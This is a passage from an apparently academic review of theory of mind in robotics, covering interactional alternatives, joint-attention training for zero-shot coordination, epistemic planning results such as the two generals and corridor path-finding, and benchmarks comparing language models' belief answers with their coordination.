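The robots described so far estimate what a person believes and then choose an action based on that estimate. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) argues that most social life does not work this way. In his view, people make sense of each other mainly by responding to each other, and engineers should build robots that do the same.

### The wave in the hallway

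Jung gives the example of a person coming towards you in a hallway who raises a hand and moves it from side to side. According to the theory-of-mind account, you recognise a wave, infer that the person intends to greet you, and wave back. Jung finds three assumptions in this account.

In one of them, which he calls "inside-out", a hidden state, such as the intention to greet, causes the behaviour, and an observer has to infer the state from the behaviour. A robot built on this assumption needs a model of people's inner states, and it has to display its own so that people can understand it.

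Under the "mentalizing" assumption, people understand each other by inference, which an observer can do without taking part. Jung traces this assumption to the false-belief task, in which a child watches a story and answers a question about a character but never interacts with that character.

The "sufficiency" assumption is that the movement and its context fully determine the meaning of a wave, so a passive observer with enough data could work it out. Software that sorts movements into fixed types such as greetings and handovers relies on this assumption, even if its designers never mention theory of mind.

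He contrasts these assumptions with two research traditions. Ethnomethodology and its offshoot, conversation analysis, study the practical methods people use to make their actions intelligible to one another. In this tradition, what counts as a greeting depends on how the other person responds to it. If you wave back at someone who was waving to a friend behind you, you learn from their reaction that the wave wasn't for you, and you can both smooth over the mistake. The second tradition is participatory sense-making, Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo's theory that interaction can produce an understanding neither person could reach alone. Engineers have begun to measure this. *AI Drawing Partner* (2025) describes a program that draws with a person and quantifies how their contributions build on one another.

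Jung wants robots to learn policies for entering, sustaining and repairing an interaction. Training would reward a robot for responding promptly, noticing whether the other person is reacting to it, and recovering when something goes wrong. A robot would say "thank you" because the situation calls for it, without first computing a state of gratitude. It would also learn about the situation from each action it takes, for example by waving, watching what happens, and revising its idea of the situation.

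His examples are language models, which produce sensible replies by predicting a plausible next action, and driving software that plans around how other drivers will react. He offers no experiment of his own, and he admits that the language models still interpret events from the viewpoint of an uninvolved observer and that the driving work covers only specific tasks.

The contrast with belief-modelling robots is also smaller than it looks. Bolander and colleagues' robot updated its model after every action and replanned when somebody did something unexpected, and a Bayesian observer revises its estimate with each step a person takes. The child in the false-belief task makes inferences from a more detached position than these machines do, although the machines mostly wait for evidence and seldom act to get it.

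### How much of theory of mind to keep

Jung credits theory of mind with major advances in robotics and accepts that it explains some of the situations people find themselves in, but he predicts that robots built on it alone will reach a plateau. He does not say which situations it explains, though a change made without someone's knowledge is an obvious candidate.

Elmadagli and Renoux (2026), in *Theory of Whose Mind?*, go further and urge researchers in social robotics to abandon the concept of theory of mind. They argue that the reasoning behind it is circular, because psychologists defined theory of mind partly by describing autistic children as lacking it, then used the false-belief task to prove that they lacked it. They also cite evidence that when autistic people improve on the task, parents and teachers do not rate their social adjustment any higher. This is a good reason not to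 treat the task as a measure of general social ability. It matters less for a delivery robot, which only needs to tell that a nurse missed something.

Bohl and van den Bos (2012), in *Toward an integrative account of social cognition*, propose studying theory of mind and direct interaction together, as an interplay of two types of mental process.

The most practical argument for doing without belief models is that a wrong estimate can do harm. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, compare a coordinator that acts on its estimates with a passive one that ignores beliefs. They set the passive score at 0 and the score with perfect knowledge at 1. If the coordinator is right with probability $a$, and acting on a wrong belief is worth $\ell$ on the same scale, its expected score is

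$$B = a + (1-a)\,\ell$$

When $\ell$ is negative, acting on the estimates pays only above the accuracy

$$a^* = \frac{|\ell|}{1+|\ell|}$$

If a wrong guess about what someone is thinking does as much harm as a right one does good, a robot must be right more than half the time for its guesses to be worth acting on. If a wrong guess does four times as much harm, it must be right more than 80% of the time. Telling a nurse that a cart has moved when she already knows wastes a few seconds, so even a poor estimate is worth acting on. The robot has to be right much more often if it takes her cart away because it thinks she has finished with it. In three simulated settings, the break-even accuracy rose with the harm done by a mistake.

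### Following a partner's attention

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Researchers often train an agent through self-play, in which it plays with a copy of itself. The copies tend to develop private conventions. Suppose two players must each pick the same card out of five without talking. One pair may settle on "always green" and another on "always purple", so a player from the first pair fails with a player from the second. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with a partner one has never trained with.

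Other-play, a 2020 method, shuffles the colours and positions separately for each agent in every training game, so "always green" cannot become a convention. But the shuffling leaves the agents with no reason to choose one card over another. People in this position would look at a card and check where the other person is looking. Psychologists call this joint attention, in which two people focus on the same thing and each is aware that the other does too.

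Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, build this into a training method called MATE, short for Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming. Each agent's neural network produces an attention map, a grid of numbers showing how much weight it gives to each part of the image. Training then works as follows:

1. Shuffle each agent's view, as in other-play.
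2. At every step, give each agent its partner's attention map from the step before, translated into its own shuffled view.
3. Use an object detector to list the objects that matter, such as the cards, and add up how much attention each agent pays to each object.
4. Reward the agent for doing well in the game, and also train its attention towards the objects its partner will attend to next.

To train attention in this way, the method gives agent $i$ a penalty at each moment $t$ of the game:

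$$\text{penalty}^i_t = -\sum_{e} q^j_t(e)\,\log p^i_t(e)$$

Here $p^i_t(e)$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention on object $e$, and $q^j_t(e)$ is the target set by its partner $j$. The loss is the average penalty over both agents and the whole game. An object the partner will attend to in δ steps gets weight $\eta^{\delta}$, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. With η = 0.9, if the partner is looking at the red card now and will look at the blue one in three steps, the weights are 1 and 0.73, which makes the targets 58% and 42%.

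Benintendi and colleagues tested the method on three games. In the card game, the agents have seven steps to point at cards before each makes a private choice. In the foraging game, two agents have 50 steps to collect eight apples on a grid, and they must pick up each apple together. In the cooking game, a version of Overcooked, only one of the two cooks can see the recipe, so the other has to work it out from the ingredients its partner carries.

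| Game | Training method | Score with training partner | Score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | Self-play | solved | chance (0.20) |
| Cards | MATE | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Foraging | Self-play | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Foraging | MATE | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | Self-play | 168 | 104 |
| Cooking | MATE | 143 | 132 |

The card game gives the clearest result, because other-play alone stayed at chance even with its training partner. Every part of MATE was necessary. Without the shuffling, agents went back to private conventions. Without the partner's attention map, or without the training towards objects, they picked matching cards no more often than chance. An older method that rewards agents for having similar attention maps did no better with strangers, presumably because a pair can learn to attend to any arbitrary spot.

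The cooking result is weaker. Other-play scored 117 with strangers, and a method that keeps agents' choices unusually random scored 125. Both scores have standard errors above 10, so MATE's lead over them could be due to chance. The cooks' views overlapped in only 262 of 400 steps, which left little opportunity for shared attention to help.

MATE agents keep no explicit estimate of what a partner believes, though they learn to anticipate where the partner will look. The method also requires one agent to pass its attention map directly to the other, which people cannot do. Two robots on a network could do this, but a robot working with a nurse would have to estimate her attention from her gaze. Benintendi and colleagues tested only AI partners.

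A different approach has since scored higher in the same kitchen. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave language models up to two hours to write a program that plays the game and improve it by pairing it with a copy of itself. The finished program runs without the language model. Programs from separate runs of the same model, which had never played together, scored between 174 and 197 when paired, depending on which of four leading models wrote them. The comparison with MATE's 132 is rough, because MATE's agents work from images and see the kitchen differently.

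The programs combine both views of coordination. They signal the convention they intend to use, notice when a partner departs from it, and form a new one, which is close to what Jung means by repair. They also model how the partner will respond and keep a private memory of past observations. Chirra and colleagues did not test the programs without the partner models, so it is not clear how much those models contribute to the scores.

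### When the partner was away

Shared attention requires both parties to be present at the same time, so it cannot help with a change that one of them missed. The three MATE games did not test this situation.

On Monday, a nurse watches a hospital robot move her cart from room 4 to room 7 and then goes on her break. On Tuesday, she leaves first and the robot moves the cart while she is away. The ward looks the same when she returns on both days, so a policy that responds only to what the robot currently observes must act the same way both times. Telling her where the cart is would interrupt her needlessly on Monday, while saying nothing would let her walk to the wrong room on Tuesday. To get both days right, the robot has to retain something from earlier that depends on whether she saw the move.

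On the interactional view, the robot can wait until she sets off for room 4, ask if she is looking for her cart, and go on from her reply. She walks a few extra steps, and the robot doesn't have to keep a record. This works well when a mistake shows early and is easy to undo. But in the pasta example from Toulouse, the robot salts the water while the cook is out of the kitchen. When she reaches for the salt, the robot has only a second or two to respond. If it is busy at the other end of the room, she salts the water again and the dinner is spoiled.

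A robot can also put the information into the environment by leaving a note in room 4 whenever it takes something away. The note corrects the nurse's false belief without the robot representing any beliefs, and it works for colleagues the robot has never met. But it clutters the ward with notes that most people don't need. Whoever wrote the rule also had to think about perspectives in advance, choosing room 4 because people look for things where they left them.

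### What a trained policy remembers

A policy trained by reward on many such mornings might learn to speak on Tuesday and stay silent on Monday, although nobody gave it a record of beliefs. By the argument above, its internal state would have to differ between the two days, so it would have learned a record of some kind. The same may be true of language models, which Jung cites as systems that interact sensibly without inferring mental states. Nobody programmed them to make such inferences, but that does not show what their internal states contain.

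There is some evidence that an agent can learn to act on what another agent sees without a built-in model of that agent. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted an experiment with chimpanzees to a simulated grid. An agent was rewarded for eating food that a dominant agent could not see and penalised for eating food that the dominant agent could see. After 20 million steps of training, the best of four versions took the food in 93% of safe cases and left it in 99% of unsafe ones. The researchers could also tell from the network's internal activity whether the dominant agent saw the food. However, the agent could work this out from where the dominant agent stood and which way it faced, so it did not need to remember what the dominant agent had seen earlier.

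*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) reports that networks with a memory, trained only on reward, learn to encode beliefs about the relevant things they cannot see. Learning to encode a partner's outdated belief is harder than learning these beliefs about the world, because the network has to keep the partner's belief separate from what it knows itself.

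The card game Yōkai comes closer to the ward, because its cards lie face down and move. Players have to group them by colour without talking. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private and moves one. The other player sees which two cards they looked at, but not the colours. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, trained agents with other-play. When the game kept showing the agents the colours they had already seen, they averaged 4.8 points with strangers. When they had to remember the colours themselves, they scored 0.0, and a network with a stronger memory reached only 0.3. Pairs of people, who also had to remember, averaged 5.7.

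In that harder setting, the best programs in the study by Chirra and colleagues averaged 6.9 with unfamiliar partners. Each program has a private memory, and the language model that writes the program decides what to store there. The two approaches differ in many other ways, so the memory may not explain the whole gap. Still, training by reward alone did not produce a usable record in this game.

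Even if training produces a record of what others know, that record may be narrow. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) argues that a network's memory need not hold a full belief, only the part that the best action depends on. A robot trained to decide whether to tell a nurse that her cart is in room 7 might store little more than "speak" or "stay silent". If a porter then asks whether she knows where the cart is, the robot may not be able to answer from that memory, but it could from a log of what she has seen.

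## How many levels of reasoning about each other are needed

Researchers disagree about how many levels of reasoning about other minds robots need. Muise and colleagues, whose planner slows down with each added level of belief, say that most of the interesting uses they have found need only one or two. Nicola Bezzo's group at the University of Virginia reports that robots designed to reason "I know that you know that I know" finish joint tasks sooner than robots that reason at one level. In the two generals problem, no finite number of levels is enough for two generals to be certain of attacking together when their messages may be lost.

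### Two generals and a messenger

Generals A and B are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win only if they attack at the same time, and they can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. A decides to attack at dawn and sends the messenger to tell B.

Bolander models the problem in dynamic epistemic logic. Let $d$ mean "A will attack at dawn". At the start there are two worlds, one with $d$ and one without, and B cannot tell them apart. The messenger may arrive or not, and A cannot tell which. Suppose he does arrive. The product update then leaves three worlds in a row:

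$$(d,\ \text{arrived}) \;\overset{A}{\longleftrightarrow}\; (d,\ \text{captured}) \;\overset{B}{\longleftrightarrow}\; (\text{not } d)$$

The real world is on the left. B knows $d$ there, because no link labelled B leads away from it. But A cannot rule out the middle world, where B does not know $d$, so A doesn't know that B knows $d$.

B can send the messenger back with a confirmation. If he gets through, A knows that B knows, but B cannot tell whether A received the confirmation, and the row grows by one world. Each further delivery does the same. After $n$ deliveries, "everyone knows that everyone knows" holds to $n$ levels and fails at level $n+1$. Common knowledge is never reached, because it requires $d$ to be true in every world that the links reach, and the world without $d$ is always at the far end of the row.

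The missing level matters even if the generals never reason about levels. Suppose they agree to attack once $n$ messages have arrived, and no smaller number is enough. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the last message never arrives, so $n-1$ messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument removes every message, so B would have to attack without knowing that A wants to.

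This rules out a guarantee, but the generals could still have a very high chance of coordinating their attack. If A sends ten messengers and each has an independent 10% chance of capture, all ten are captured about once in ten billion attempts. Bolander's model has no probabilities, so it treats that case the same as any other.

Few tasks in a building require two agents to act at the same instant without seeing each other. A nurse and a robot lifting a bed together are both at the bed, and this co-presence gives them common knowledge, which they could not get from messages alone. If the robot messages the nurse that her cart is in room 7, she can fetch it even if the robot doesn't know she has read the message.

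### A corridor with an alcove

*Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty* (Nebel, Bolander and colleagues, 2019) analyses a milder problem, in which robots can see each other but cannot talk. Agents stand on different cells of a map and move one at a time to a neighbouring empty cell. Each agent knows its own destination but has only a list of possible destinations for every other agent, and no cell is on two agents' lists. An agent that has arrived can announce this, for example by visibly powering down, but then may not move again.

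*Better Eager Than Lazy* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a corridor with three cells and an alcove off the middle one. Robot S starts at the left end and wants to reach the right end. Robot C starts at the right end and wants to reach the middle. If both robots know all this, five moves are enough: C goes through the middle cell into the alcove, S moves past to the right end, and C returns to the middle.

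Now suppose that C thinks S may want the alcove, and S thinks C may want the left end. C no longer has a good reason to step into the alcove, because S might need that cell. In the solution, which takes seven moves, S moves into the alcove first. C then goes to the left end, the only cell where it blocks neither of S's possible destinations. S leaves the alcove for the right end and powers down, and C moves to the middle.

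S can find this plan only through second-order reasoning, by considering what C does not know about S. When S plans C's moves, it has to ignore what it knows about its own destination and allow for both possibilities, as C will. If S considered only where C might be going, it could wait forever for C to step into the alcove.

S's plan is an implicitly coordinated policy, as Engesser and colleagues defined it. Nebel and colleagues show that such a plan needs to branch only at "stepping stones". At a stepping stone, one agent can reach all its possible destinations without anyone else moving, and whichever one it chooses, the others can still finish. C creates a stepping stone for S by going to the left end. Because plans need to branch only at stepping stones, any solvable problem has a solution whose length grows no faster than the fourth power of the number of cells.

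### Waiting forever and moving forever

Suppose S and C know each other's destinations, and each makes its own plan. They could use the five-move plan, which starts with C, or the seven-move plan, which starts with S. If S chooses the five-move plan and C chooses the seven-move plan, each waits for the other to start, and neither ever moves.

Bolander and colleagues (2016) call an agent lazy if it leaves the next action to others whenever some successful plan allows this, and eager if it acts itself whenever some successful plan allows this. Eager agents cannot all end up waiting, but they can interfere with each other. In one example, a chess piece stands in the middle of a row of five cells, and the goal is to get it to either end. Agent 1 can only move it left, and agent 2 can only move it right. If both are eager in this simple sense, agent 1 may move it left and agent 2 may move it back,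 and this may go on forever.

Agents can avoid this problem by considering only the shortest plans. Once agent 1 has moved the piece to cell 2, the left end is one step away and the right end is three, so agent 2 does not move it. The researchers call agents that follow this rule optimally eager.

The agents also have to agree on which plan is shortest. Suppose agent 1 is unsure whether the piece is in cell 3 or cell 4, and agent 2 is unsure whether it is in cell 2 or cell 3. By agent 1's reckoning, moving it left could take three steps, while agent 2 could finish on the right in two at most. Agent 1 therefore waits for agent 2. Agent 2 reasons the same way in reverse, so both wait. Bolander and colleagues solve this by measuring the cost of each action from the perspective of whoever carries it out:

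$$\kappa_\pi(s) = 1 + \max_{a \in \pi(s)}\ \max_{s' \in s^i \otimes a} \kappa_\pi(s')$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the set of actions that the policy π prescribes in situation $s$, agent $i$ carries out action $a$, and $s'$ is any outcome that $i$ considers possible. The cost is 0 once the policy prescribes nothing more. Agent 2 must consider that the piece may be in cell 2, so the cost of moving right is now three steps, the same as moving left. Because the costs are equal, both agents try to act, and the first move determines the direction.

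If all agents have the same information throughout and plan for every situation that might come up, optimally eager agents always succeed. If their information differs, no type of agent succeeds on every problem. For example, both ends of the row may be valid targets, while agent 1 knows only about the left one and agent 2 only about the right one. Each has only one plan that it knows will work, so they move the piece back and forth forever, no matter how they choose among plans.

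Path-finding is a narrower problem, and Nebel and colleagues get stronger results by adding a rule. A conservative agent always replans from the starting position, and its new plan must begin with the moves already made. No plan may pass through the same situation twice, so the agents cannot loop. The table gives the results for problems in which at least one agent starts with a plan it knows will work.

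| How the agents plan | Everyone knows all destinations | Each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy | may wait forever | may wait forever |
| Eager | may move forever | may move forever |
| Eager, shortest plans only | always succeed | may move forever |
| Eager and conservative | always succeed, perhaps after exponentially many moves | always succeed, perhaps after exponentially many moves |
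| Eager and conservative, shortest plans only | always succeed in a reasonable number of moves | always succeed in a reasonable number of moves |

"Reasonable" here means that the number of moves is at most polynomial in the size of the map. Without the restriction to shortest plans, ten robots each one step from their destinations could pass through about a thousand arrangements before they finish.

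The approach in the third row fails when destinations are private. An agent counts the steps to its real destination, while the others have to allow for its furthest possible one, so they disagree about which plan is shortest. Under the rule in the last row, an agent whose plan has to start with another agent's move plans from that other agent's perspective, in which the planning agent's destination is unknown. All agents who do this calculate the same plan length, which removes the disagreement.

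The success guarantee takes a lot of computation. Deciding whether a plan of at most $k$ steps exists is NP-complete when everyone knows the destinations and PSPACE-complete, which is generally thought to be harder, when they don't. With a fixed number of agents $c$ on a map of $n$ cells, it takes time at most on the order of $n^{c^2+c}$, which is $n^6$ for two agents and $n^{20}$ for four.

### Reading a destination from a move

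These agents fail in some corridors that people would find easy. Nebel's *Some Thoughts on Forward Induction in Multi-Agent-Path Finding Under Destination Uncertainty* describes a row of five cells with a siding off the middle one. Agent S is in cell 2 and wants to reach cell 4, but agent C thinks S may want cell 1. C is in cell 4 and wants to reach cell 2, but S thinks C may want cell 5.

S moves into the siding. Under the rules so far, this doesn't help, because S might want cell 1, and C would cut it off from there by moving to cell 2. But if S had wanted cell 1, it would have gone straight there, so C can conclude that S wants cell 4, move to cell 2 and let S go there. This reasoning is forward induction, which Bolander hopes to add to dynamic epistemic logic. It solves a problem that the earlier rules could not.

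It also makes S more dependent on C. S moves into the siding because it expects C to work out what the move means. If C does not, C sees no safe move and both are stuck. Nebel concludes that all agents have to use the same level of reasoning. At least when a robot's plan relies on what its partner will infer, the robot cannot make up for the partner's shallow reasoning by reasoning more deeply.

Sometimes an agent can inform the others only by staying still. If C had started in the siding, it could rule out cell 5 only by staying put, but an observer cannot tell a deliberate pause from a slow start. Nebel suggests adding an explicit "wait" action that the others can see, or having the agent step out of the siding and back.

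### Why depth is hard to compute

The generals' row of worlds helps explain why no algorithm can tell, for every epistemic planning problem, whether it has a solution. The length of the row can store a number. Delivering a message adds one to it, and Bolander describes another action that subtracts one. With several such rows, a planning problem can simulate a simple machine with two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. An algorithm that could always tell whether a plan exists could therefore also tell whether any given program eventually stops, which no algorithm can do.

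Whether a type of problem is decidable depends largely on what the conditions of its actions may mention:

- If conditions and effects involve only plain facts, such as where the messenger is, an algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists. The generals' problem is of this type.
- If a condition may mention what one agent knows, and actions can also change physical facts, no algorithm can. Two agents and six basic facts are enough.
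- If a condition may have two levels, such as "A knows that B knows", no algorithm can, even when actions change nothing physical.

The first type is manageable because two situations that agree on every statement up to, say, second order still agree up to second order after any of its actions. A planner with a second-order goal can therefore ignore deeper differences, which leaves finitely many situations to check. This no longer holds for an action that is possible only if B knows $d$, because what is true at one level after the action depends on what was true one level deeper before it. Over a long plan, the planner may need any number of levels.

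If a robot may speak to the nurse only when she does not know where her cart is, that action is of the second type. The robot might solve most of the problems it meets in practice, but no general method can determine when it should give up looking for a plan.

Capping the depth of reasoning avoids this. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) describes a planner that merges possible worlds that match up to a chosen order of belief. The planner starts with a low cap and raises it until it finds a plan. Each additional level adds another exponential to its worst-case running time.

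### Robots out of contact

Bezzo's group has tried deeper reasoning on teams of robots that lose radio contact. The group calls a robot's belief about a teammate first order, its belief about what the teammate believes about the robot itself second order, and its belief about what the teammate believes about another teammate third order. The last two are equally deep if we count nesting, as in the story of Murat and Ayla, because both have the form "I think that she thinks". The experiments therefore compare one level with two. None of these robots stores a belief as deep as "I know that you know that I know".

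*Robust Online Epistemic Replanning of Multi-Robot Missions* (Bramblett, Miloradović and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts from a central plan. The plan gives each robot a route, with some crossings so that the robots come within radio range now and then. Once out of contact, each robot tracks where its teammates would be if they followed their routes at full speed, 80% or 60%, and where they would expect to find it at each of these speeds. A robot with a fault keeps to one of these expected positions so that the others can still find it. If a teammate is missing, the robot that detects this tells any others in range, and they share out the remaining tasks and the search.

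The simulated teams had 10 to 50 tasks and one or two faults. The baseline took the quickest routes and searched for robots only when they failed to return. The new planner accepted routes up to 30% longer to allow more meetings, and still finished sooner in every scenario. Its advantage grew with a second fault but shrank in larger teams, where meetings between all the robots were sparser. The baseline lacked both the planned meetings and the second-order beliefs, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

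A year later, the group removed the radio altogether. In Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo (2025), in *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems*, the robots know where all the goals are and must work out from each other's movements who is heading for which. Robot $i$ estimates the probability that a robot is heading for goal $g$ like this:

$$P_i(g) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k e_i^{(k)}(g)\Big), \qquad e_i^{(k)}(g) = \exp\big(-h_i^{(k)}(g)/\eta\big)$$

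Here $h$ measures how badly the movement fits the goal, for example by the remaining distance. η sets how quickly the evidence fades, and $k$ is the level of reasoning. At higher levels, the robot estimates how a movement looks to its teammates and prefers movements that will leave the team less uncertain. In the laboratory, this produced exaggerated curves towards one goal, as a person might step pointedly to one side to let somebody pass.

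When the robots had to meet at one goal, success rates fell steeply as teams grew if the robots used no reasoning about others or only one level, but barely changed if they reasoned more deeply. When teams had to share 20 to 45 tasks, depth made little difference for pairs of robots but a clear difference for teams of four or more. Bramblett and colleagues also offer a proof that deeper reasoning reduces uncertainty, assuming that errors average out across robots. But a robot works out what its teammates see from its own sensor readings, so an error in those readings affects every level. The formula also adds a term for each level, which makes the robot more confident even if the extra terms repeat what it already knew.

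The group's latest planner, from *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (2026), controls the silent robots as they search for a shared task, which here needs the whole team. A robot that finds the task can wait there or fetch a teammate. To fetch one, it appears unexpectedly on the teammate's side farther from the task. Robots in this system react to a surprise meeting by exploring away from the robot they met, so the teammate heads towards the task.

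In one example, the blue robot finds the task, works out that the red robot will take longest to get there, and goes to fetch red. The green robot then arrives at the empty site. It reconstructs where blue has probably been, concludes that blue found the task and went for red, and waits. Green has to consider how the search looked to blue at the time. Robots also use second-order beliefs while moving. A robot that has gone around an obstacle speeds up to return to where its teammates expect it, so that they can intercept it if they need to.

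When the planner chose to fetch, it saved 169 seconds on average, or 20.8%. In one run with three real robots, the team finished in 115 seconds, compared with 199 for the baseline, a saving of 42%. The published figure of 57.8% is the team's time as a share of the baseline's.

| Planner | Simulated teams | Baseline | Result in simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bramblett and colleagues, 2024 | 2–5 | quickest routes, then a search for missing robots | faster in every scenario | 3 drones |
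| Bramblett and colleagues, 2025 | 2–8 | no reasoning about others; one level | more successful in both goal-reaching tests, and faster at shared tasks | 3 and 4 ground robots |
| *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations*, 2026 | 2–4 | one level, without fetching | as fast or faster in 93.3% of 600 trials | 2 and 3 ground robots |

The 93.3% includes ties, in which the robot that found the task saw no benefit in fetching anyone. The baseline robots also never fetch, so the comparison does not separate the effect of deeper reasoning from the effect of fetching. A robot that reasons at one level could still predict a teammate's path and intercept it. It would go wrong mainly when another robot had already fetched that teammate, which cannot happen with only two robots. The experiment did not isolate those cases.

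### How deep people go

People seem to use few levels when they reason about strangers. In 1995 the economist Rosemarie Nagel had groups of players each choose a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to choose at random, averaging 50, picks 33. One who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and repeating this step without end leads to 0. Most first choices fitted one or two steps of reasoning, and few players went beyond three.

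That game is competitive and rewards outguessing the others by exactly one step, so its results may reveal little about two people in a corridor. But they do suggest that a robot's plan should not depend on a person correctly interpreting a move into a siding, even though adults can follow more deeply nested beliefs in a story if someone spells them out.

### An experiment that would settle it

Most existing comparisons change the depth of reasoning and something else at once, such as fetching or planned meetings. A better test would use one planner with the same actions and limit the depth to zero, one, two or three levels. Researchers would test every version from the same starting positions and record both computing time and success rate.

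The test problems would need to require different depths of reasoning. A cart that moves while the nurse is away requires one level. The corridor with the alcove requires two, as does a nurse who secretly saw the cart move while a colleague thinks she missed it. The test should also include different partners, such as robots capped at fewer levels and people who have not practised with the system. As Nebel's siding shows, a robot that does well with copies of itself may fail with a partner who reasons less deeply.

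The result would still depend on how often cases that need deeper reasoning occur in a real building. Researchers could estimate this from a few weeks of location records on a ward by counting how often people act on false beliefs about an object and how often they act on false beliefs about what a colleague knows. If the second kind occurs once for every thousand of the first, a robot could reason at one level and ask a question when it gets confused.

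## Whether tests of belief reasoning predict coordination

An agent can correctly infer what its partner believes, however many levels deep, and still fail to act on it. A language model that reads the story of the nurse and her cart will probably answer that she will look in room 4. The same model, when it controls the delivery robot, may let her walk there without telling her that the cart has moved. Researchers disagree about how well a model's answers to such questions predict how it acts with a partner. Most of the evidence on belief reasoning in language models comes from questions, because asking them is much easier than running trials with a partner.

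### Answering and acting

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a partner by responding rationally to the partner's behaviour. They argue that most benchmarks for language models measure only the literal kind, because researchers modelled them on tests for people. This approach has some support in children, since those who passed Wimmer and Perner's belief question could usually also use the boy's belief to work out where he would send a friend or a rival. Riemer and colleagues think it is a fallacy to expect abilities that go together in people to go together in language models.

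They found that many open models predicted a partner's behaviour well but responded to it badly, even when the partner followed a very simple rule. For example, a model might predict that a porter will park his trolley on the left of the corridor, as he always does, and still send its robot up the left side. Conversely, the MATE agents, which learned to follow a partner's attention, coordinated with strangers but kept no estimate of beliefs from which to answer a question.

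A right answer may not show that the model worked out what someone believes. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports on small models trained on such benchmarks by reinforcement learning. Models with 7 billion parameters learned to write out who believed what. Models with 3 billion or fewer also reached high accuracy, but their answers were very short and contained little reasoning. Sceptics about the false-belief task have the same worry about children, who might pass it by using a rule of thumb.

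Belief questions could still serve as a quick screening test if models that answer them well also tend to coordinate well.

### Homes with private notes

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on both answering questions and acting in the same tasks. Its 300 tasks are set in simulated homes, and most involve three agents. Each agent receives private notes, such as which rooms it cannot enter or which cabinet is the right one. It can send only a few messages, and in more than half of the tasks it can message only certain teammates.

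In one task, the team had to put a picture frame on a particular kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knew which cabinet but could not enter the kitchen, and agent 1 knew where the frame was. Agent 0 should have passed on the cabinet's number at once, but it spent 15 turns on other jobs. Meanwhile, agent 1 guessed the wrong cabinet and sent agent 2 there with the frame. The episode was nearly over when agent 0 finally spoke up.

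Each task has a formal goal with a physical part and a knowledge part, for example

$$\text{on}(\text{bowl}, \text{table}) \wedge K_0 K_1\, \text{on}(\text{bowl}, \text{table})$$

Only the physical part decides whether the team succeeds. After the episode, the researchers turn the knowledge part into questions, such as what agent 1 would report about the bowl. This is a narrower kind of functional theory of mind than the one Riemer and colleagues describe, because the agents never have to adapt to an unfamiliar partner over many encounters.

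A program writes the tasks and checks that each has a solution. A team then tries each task with all of its members' notes shared. If the team still fails, the problem is in finding or moving objects, and the program rejects the task. Without this check, 51% of the tasks were impossible even with full information.

The table gives average scores over three attempts at each task. No model completed any hard task on all three attempts.

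| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: beliefs reported | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: beliefs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
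| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but cannot reliably use it. On the hard tasks, part of the gap between belief answers and task completion, which seems to support this conclusion, came from how the tasks were selected. The program accepted a task only if the screening model failed it with private notes and solved it with all notes revealed. For the hard set, 90% of the examples the program imitated were tasks that leading models had already failed. Nobody screened for tasks on which models got the belief questions wrong. On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the belief questions correctly.

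Answering a belief question is also easier than completing a task. The question names the object and the fact, so the answer is little more than true, false or unknown, while a task takes a long series of correct steps.

The two standard scores have a correlation of zero among the four models with complete runs. Across all seven models the correlation is 0.63, but the last three models in the table had missing runs, which the researchers counted as failures on both measures. Four models are far too few to show whether one score predicts the other, and judging from the percentages, each model attempted only about 40 tasks in each set.

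Juneja and colleagues read 40 of the failures and traced 37 to agents mishandling who knew what. In seven, an agent withheld a fact until its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its physical task but didn't make sure that the teammate who needed to know about it did. In four, an agent wasted scarce messages, for example by twice trying to contact a teammate it could not reach.

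The researchers normally rejected private notes that told agents how to coordinate. When they allowed notes such as "ask agent 1 to open the fridge and relay the result to agent 2", the average completion rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, so the agents could carry out a good plan for sharing information more often than they could think of one.

### Newer models and the trouble with video

The newest models tested in EnactToM date from the first half of 2026. *SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested later ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. Its 1,172 questions are about images and videos from simulated homes, in which one agent wears the camera and watches a partner. The 14 types of question range from what the partner can see to what the camera wearer should do.

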